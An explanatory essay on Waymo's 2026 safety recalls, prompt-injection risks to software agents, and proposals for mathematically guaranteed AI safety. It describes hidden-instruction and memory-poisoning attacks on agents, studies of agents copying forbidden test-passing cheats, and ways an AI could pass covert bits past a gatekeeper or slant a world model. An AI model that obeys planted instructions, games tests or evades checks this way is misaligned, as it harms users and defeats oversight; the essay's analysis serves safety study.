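On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop its cars from operating at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These were interim measures. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

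### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars had encountered closed roads before. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Traffic Chaos by Entering Closed Road in San Francisco* (2024) records an incident two years earlier in which Waymo cars blocked a freeway ramp and then drove down a closed road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 instances of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. One car in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. This suggests a perception failure, but the filing doesn't state whether the software had a category for ramp closure signs. If it didn't, the specification was missing a category.

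Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first is a wrong response and the second a failure of recognition, and Waymo doesn't say which applied to each car.

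A passenger's account doesn't settle whether the car recognised the construction zone. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, Elliot Slade said that his car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up while a highway patrol car pursued it. The attempts to merge suggest that the software had detected a problem ahead. But the car should have slowed down if it had detected that it was among road workers, so by then it may not have recognised the construction zone.

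Waymo took its cars off freeways again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority than other hazards. It also made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one, so the car no longer has to confirm the zone first. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

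### The freeway ban and the November recalls

Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country.

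On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles over how they handled closed lanes. The filing, as Wilkins quotes it, describes both "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" the lanes, so it leaves open the same question as the previous filing.

Another reason for the DMV's ban was that a Waymo car tried to pass a highway patrol car during a traffic break, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. No sign or road marking forbids overtaking, and at any moment most of the lanes beside the patrol car are empty. A model that treated the patrol car as another vehicle, with a position and a speed, would show plenty of room to pass.

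The traffic break is the most likely of these incidents to involve a condition that nobody had specified, although it is unclear from the published accounts whether Waymo's software had a rule for it. A person can handle a traffic break without a rule. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he didn't know what a traffic break was when he first drove into one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

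Waymo's other November recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

The car had recognised the officer, so the condition was specified. It seems to have failed when its sensors stopped detecting the officer, although the instruction still applied. Sensor readings can be the same whether an officer is hidden or has left, so the safe response is to keep obeying the last signal until there is evidence that it no longer applies. It is unclear from the reports whether the software stopped tracking the officer or kept doing so and the car drove on anyway. Waymo finished updating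 its cars on 6 November.

### How long each remedy lasted

| Problem | Remedy | Time until the next known incident |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | New software, complete on 17 November 2025 | At most 8 weeks |
| Floods | Weather limits and map changes, 20 April 2026 | No date available |
| Construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures, from late April 2026 | At most 4 weeks |
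| Construction zones | New software and better information about planned closures, with a return to freeways from 25 June 2026 | About 14 weeks |
| Closed lanes | Update of 6 November 2026 | 3 days |
| Closed lanes | No freeway driving, since mid-November 2026 | None possible while the pause lasts |
| Officers directing traffic | New software, complete on 6 November 2026 | In use for less than a month |

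In a June post, *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman lists the flood restrictions among three quick fixes that were followed by further problems. He doesn't describe a later flood, so it is hard to judge how well the restrictions worked.

The June update appears to have lasted longest, but 14 weeks without a reported failure are not strong evidence that it helped. No filing gives the number of freeway miles driven or closures handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether the failure rate fell.

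The incidents also come in clusters, with all 13 of the spring entries happening on three days. Every car runs much the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Human drivers make mistakes more independently. The 13 entries may therefore be little more useful than three observations for estimating how often such situations arise.

Of these remedies, only a software change lets the car handle the condition while service continues. But this depends on finding the cause, and in the spring Waymo named two possible causes without distinguishing between them. A software change can also create new faults, as the August 2025 release did with school buses.

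Narrowing the scope of operation is much faster. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, before it had a final remedy. But weather limits and map changes work only if somebody knows in advance where the condition will occur. A storm can flood a road that has never flooded before, and a crew can put out its cones an hour early or on a different stretch of road than planned. In the spring, seven cars entered construction zones within a month of the first restrictions, which supports Koopman's conclusion that such restrictions are hard to get right in practice.

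Keeping cars off freeways altogether avoids this problem because it requires no forecast or list of closures. The car's map already shows which roads are freeways. However, this remedy inconveniences passengers the most, because they lose the fastest routes.

Koopman wonders whether the fixes fail because Waymo has moved towards end-to-end learning. With a single learned system, it would be hard to correct one behaviour without disturbing others. The filings don't describe the software in enough detail to tell whether this is the cause. In the school-bus case, Waymo could trace the fault to a change in one method and its effect on a particular feature.

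The conditions behind these recalls were ordinary. School buses, floods, roadworks and police officers would be on almost any list of things a car might meet. The argument that rare, unlisted events have a heavy tail could still be right, because recalls are a biased sample. A manufacturer recalls its cars for a problem it can name, usually after several similar incidents, so a strange event that happens once may never lead to a recall. But the recalls do show that adding a condition to the list is not enough, since several of these cars had recognised the condition and still did the wrong thing.

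### 82 per cent fewer injury crashes

Waymo found that the same fleet was involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Rivers gives the company's figure for serious crashes as 95 per cent fewer.

These results are compatible with the recalls. Waymo's explanation, in a statement that Wilkins quotes, is that its cars reduce the crashes that come from human impairment, distraction and error. Those are failures in ordinary driving, where the car's environment model is good. An invented example shows how a car could be much safer overall and still be worse than people in unusual situations:

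| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in ordinary situations | 95 | 3 |
| Injury crashes in unusual situations | 5 | 15 |
| Total over the same distance | 100 | 18 |

The automated cars in this example have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall, but three times as many in unusual situations. Waymo's real figures may divide quite differently between ordinary and unusual situations, and its cars may be better than people in both, but the total alone isn't enough to tell.

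The crash record also leaves out most of what the recalls describe. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault it identified, and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. A car that speeds through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the analysis but no injuries. Such incidents are warnings of possible crashes, and a fleet may have many of them before somebody is hurt.

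It is also uncertain how far the comparison applies to freeways. In its January 2026 letter, Waymo said its published safety data compares its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, which exclude freeways. All 24 construction-zone and closed-lane incidents in the 2026 recalls were on freeways.

Waymo's record with school buses should be directly comparable with that of human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't include the figures. Even if human drivers do it more often per encounter than Waymo's cars did, the recall would still be justified, because the company had found a fault that it could correct in every car within two weeks, which isn't possible with human drivers.

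Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is so large that only a very big error could reverse it. The record is good evidence that a system with an incomplete environment model can do better than people on average, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower for everybody. Passengers on city streets may be much safer than they would be with a human driver, while people repairing a freeway at night face a risk that has almost no effect on the average. California's decision fits both sets of evidence, because it removed the cars from the roads where they kept entering work zones and let them continue on city streets.

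## Software agents and proposals to prove them safe

A software agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using other software. It may read email and web pages, fill in forms, send messages and run code. A car acts on the world through its steering, brakes and motor, but an agent that can run code can do whatever a program can do, so nobody can list its possible actions. Its environment is also harder to map. Most roads change slowly enough for a map to be useful, while anyone who can publish a page or send an email can change a software agent's environment.

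Sifakis distinguishes controllable actions, which an agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which come from its environment. In traffic, physics limits the uncontrollable actions. There is a limit to how hard a car can brake, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front. There is no similar limit on what a software agent may encounter on a web page.

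### Text that acts as an instruction

Suppose a company's agent summarises invoices from suppliers. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the payroll file to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads for its work.

In the usual account of a system and its environment, a sensor reading can mislead the system but can't give it a new goal. A false laser reading, for example, may make a car misjudge a gap without changing its destination. A language model receives the user's request and an invoice as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data, so the model may follow text in the invoice as if it were an instruction from the user.

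A rule such as "ignore instructions in documents" doesn't solve the problem. A user may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, and "pay within 30 days" is an instruction the company probably wants to follow. Text is ambiguous in a way that a device driver's interface is not, because the same sentence can be a proper request in one task and an attack in another. No rule based on the text alone can be right in both.

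Browser agents are especially exposed to attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that any page, embedded document, advertisement or script may carry malicious instructions, and that an attacker can exploit the many actions a browser allows. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes how each addition to an agent gives attackers another way to attack it. If an agent has a long-term memory, an attacker can plant a record that takes effect in a later task, when a monitor that checks only the current page would find nothing wrong. A long, harmless conversation can also push the safety instructions out of the limited text a model can consider at once.

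### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to find such attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Gray Swan and its co-authors report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3.2 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and every model was vulnerable.

Anthropic has published figures for two later models. VentureBeat reports those for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports those for its successor, Opus 5.

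| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition | Rate per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | By the 200th | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | By the 200th | 57.1% |
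| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | After 15 | 2.0% |

Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in one setting, but most attackers succeeded in another, so a single injection rate for a model means little without a description of the environment in which it was measured.

Repeated attempts are also not independent. If each had a separate 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would reach 78.6 per cent after about eight attempts and be almost certain to succeed by the 200th. Some situations must therefore be much easier to attack than others. An average success rate does not show this, just as a camera's average miss rate does not show that it misses the same pedestrian in every frame.

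Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a test of 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Attackers don't choose at random, and one who finds a text that works can put it on a public page, where it reaches every agent that visits. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, 10,000 visits would result in about 50 successful attacks.

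None of these figures measures attacks on agents in ordinary use, where the rate could be higher or lower. Most web pages contain no attack, and a casual attacker may give up sooner than a competitor would. But a live agent may have tools and permissions that the test left out, and attackers can keep looking for weaknesses after the test ends. Fixed tests also go out of date, so the team behind the competition plans to update its results every quarter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held repeated rounds, most recently in August 2026, and has organised a three-week contest against agents in the software that companies deploy. That contest should give a better estimate of the live risk.

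Test environments can also contain things their designers do not intend to put at risk. The UK AI Security Institute used one in July 2026 that included real people's projects.

### Agents that cheat in company

Other agents are often part of an agent's environment, and testing each agent alone leaves them out. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the effect of other agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code and fail that test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

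Seven per cent of agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents that rarely cheat in solo tests can therefore cheat often in a team. Suppose 16 agents each have an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating in the first round, and the automatic check accepts any cheat. At least one agent will cheat in 69 per cent of teams. If the others then behave as in the experiment, about two-thirds of all agents will cheat in the second round.

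The size of the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may not hold in other settings.

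The 44 per cent in the first row comes from a sentence in the team instructions, not from teammates. The sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, changed their environment enough to change their behaviour. With it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, and without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and both seem to matter. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, or they may simply learn a working method from the record. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the first explanation. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. This supports the second explanation, since a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test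 just as well as an accepted one.

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels on the code, 30 per cent of agents were cheating by the end of the first problem. Warnings from honest agents kept this to 12 per cent. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread also depends heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how common such spread is in deployed teams. Still, a solo test relies on an unstated assumption about the environment, that the agent won't see others cheat. A developer who wants a solo test's result to hold for a team has to specify what the agents can read about each other's work and how the system labels it.

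### Guaranteed Safe AI

Testing can't cover every page or every teammate. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that powerful AI systems should come with mathematical guarantees as well. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the three parts of the proposal:

- A world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of an output from the AI.
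- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model.

This approach uses an environment model, a specification and a proof, as ordinary formal verification does, but engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network itself. The AI can reach its answer in any way, as long as it also supplies a proof that the answer is safe. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the answer if the check fails. For an electricity grid, the AI might propose a schedule for the power stations, and the gatekeeper would pass it on only if it came with a valid proof that the risk of overloading a line was below a set limit.

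The guarantee can be a bound on probability, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that a component overheats. A weaker guarantee is an estimate that approaches the correct bound as the computer runs longer, though nobody can be sure how close it is at any moment.

Everything then depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options roughly from weakest to strongest:

- no explicit world model
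- a learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect
- a learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people can test against known science
- models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited
- models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics
- no particular model, because the proof covers every possible world

The learned driving simulators described earlier belong to the second grade. A short Scenic program that experts have reviewed comes closer to the fourth, though it describes a much smaller world. The last grade makes no assumptions about the environment, but few useful safety claims are true in every possible world.

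### Thirty-six trillion cells

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) begins with the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal faults, but this check proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

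Living things are harder to model than landers. Suppose a machine that makes DNA has to come with a proof that its products can't harm people. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so at that rate a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

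Societies are also hard to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read or hear it, and the user might post it online or put it in a speech. Even the specification is unclear, because a true photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the function of much human RNA is still unknown and that the proposed proofs would need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

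### Reply one: the model can be conservative

Ammann answers that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is always true. The model doesn't need complete data about the starting state, because it can allow for every state consistent with the measurements.

Ammann applies this to the virus. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres instead of a whole body. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of work but a far smaller problem than Dickson's.

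The reply shows that Dickson overstated what a proof needs, but not that the smaller model is sound. Two viral proteins might together open a cell that neither could open alone, and a check of single pairs would miss this. Dickson also mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA, which requires no virus to enter a cell. Modellers can add each route to the check once they think of it, but they can't be sure they have thought of them all, which is McCarthy's qualification problem again.

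Conservative models also rule out harmless actions. A car checked against a worst-case model of traffic, for example, would never leave its garage. Ammann accepts that the check would rule out some useful gene therapies, and suggests allowing a risky sequence if doctors have an antibody against it. Ammann also concedes that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities. Nobody has shown that a model of biology conservative enough to be sound would still allow much useful work.

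The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so a run-time monitor that compares the model's predictions with events checks the proof's main assumption. A commenter on Ammann's post who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted is therefore mistaken to add that a real guarantee would make such monitoring pointless.

### Reply two: the task can be narrow

Another answer is to prove less. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to Hatfield-Dodds that the plan was for a board of experts to approve a list of DNA sequences, not to compute which ones are safe. The proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else.

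This works much better because the claim is now about a machine that engineers design rather than the human body. But the board still has to make a biological judgment about each sequence, and a customer might join two approved fragments into something the board never considered. Someone also has to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware for this.

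Ammann recommends the approach for areas with solid scientific models, such as power grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what individual people do. Those exclusions cover much of what software agents are for. The same commenter complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood tasks when asked whether the method is feasible, and the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow applications could add up, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it is a more modest claim than saying the method can make general AI systems safe.

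The proposal includes one way to limit an AI's influence over people without a model of the human mind. The gatekeeper accepts an answer only with a proof that no other answer is correct. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. Few office tasks have only one correct answer, though. An agent that can choose among 1,000 acceptable versions of an email can convey about 10 bits in a single message. Another commenter points out that the time an AI takes to answer could also carry information.

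### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical systems as well as software, and it has since changed direction twice.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain most of the abilities needed anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. First-round projects, including one on supply chains for medicines, could continue to their scheduled end.

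Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, sets out the new plan in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which is for large groups of AI agents to produce verified software far faster than people can. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The first application is cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects that share £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Applications to energy grids and clinical trials remain ambitions, but the programme ends in 2027.

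ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so it wasn't conceding that physical world models are impossible. But the change returns the programme to environments made of computing equipment, where formal verification has always worked best. Earlier projects produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard, and AI could make such work much cheaper.

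A proof of this kind shows that a system's behaviour stays within its specification, as ARIA (2026) puts it in its call for cybersecurity projects. A verified firewall would pass only the traffic its rules allow. If those rules allow email, it would pass the invoice with the hidden instruction, and the proof would still be correct. Verified software could limit the damage by keeping the agent that reads invoices away from the payroll file, without having to define what counts as an injection. Someone would still have to decide what each agent can access, and every permission removed makes the agent less useful.

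### Reply three: AI can build the model

The last answer is that AI will write the models too. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but expected little help with modelling until AI was far beyond human level. The prediction about proofs has held up very well, and AI systems are now far better at writing them. Modelling is harder to judge, because a proof checker can verify a proof but there is no comparable way to check whether a model has left out something important, such as the fire hose.

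Ammann wants AI to help human modellers, for example by finding surprising consequences of a draft model, and wants people to be able to audit the result. An AI that has read the whole scientific literature may well think of hazards that a team of engineers would miss. But the AI that writes the model may overlook the same things as the AI whose plans the model is supposed to check. If the AI writing the model is untrustworthy, it could leave out one variable so that a dangerous plan can be proved safe. The 2026 thesis notes that as machines take over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit with particular care.

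The thesis also supports learned certificates. Suppose a network gives every state of a power grid a score. If all starting states score below 1, all dangerous states score above 1, and no step that the model permits can raise a score past 1, the grid never reaches a dangerous state. Finding such a score is hard, but checking one is much easier, so a small trusted program can check a score found by a large untrusted one. The proof applies to the real grid only if the model permits every step the real grid can take.

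Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents should learn a checkable model and keep correcting it as they work. When an agent meets something new, the method has these steps:

1. A language model proposes a specification and writes a small program that describes how the new surroundings behave.
2. A model checker tests whether the specification holds in that program and returns any counterexamples.
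3. The language model revises the program.
4. The agent acts on the result, collects new experience and starts again.

The fourth step matters most because it compares the program with the world, while the second compares it only with the specification. Delgrange also wants each part of the model to include a measure of its reliability. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot has learned the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

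The amount of data required can be large. Suppose the robot has driven the shortcut 20 times without a collision. At 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that the risk per trip is below about 14 per cent. After 3,000 clean trips through the main corridor, the limit there is about 0.1 per cent. A robot that compared these limits would rightly stay in the corridor, where the evidence of safety is stronger.

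Delgrange presents this as an agenda, without experiments, and acknowledges several obstacles. Current estimates of a learned model's error are very conservative and usually assume that conditions stay the same, and the methods with the best guarantees don't yet scale to large environments. The plan still improves on a fixed model because it treats unfamiliar places as unsafe until the data show otherwise. It gives less protection against something new in a familiar place. If the warehouse reroutes its forklifts through the main corridor overnight, the robot will still treat the corridor as safe the next morning, because its data come from 3,000 trips without incident.
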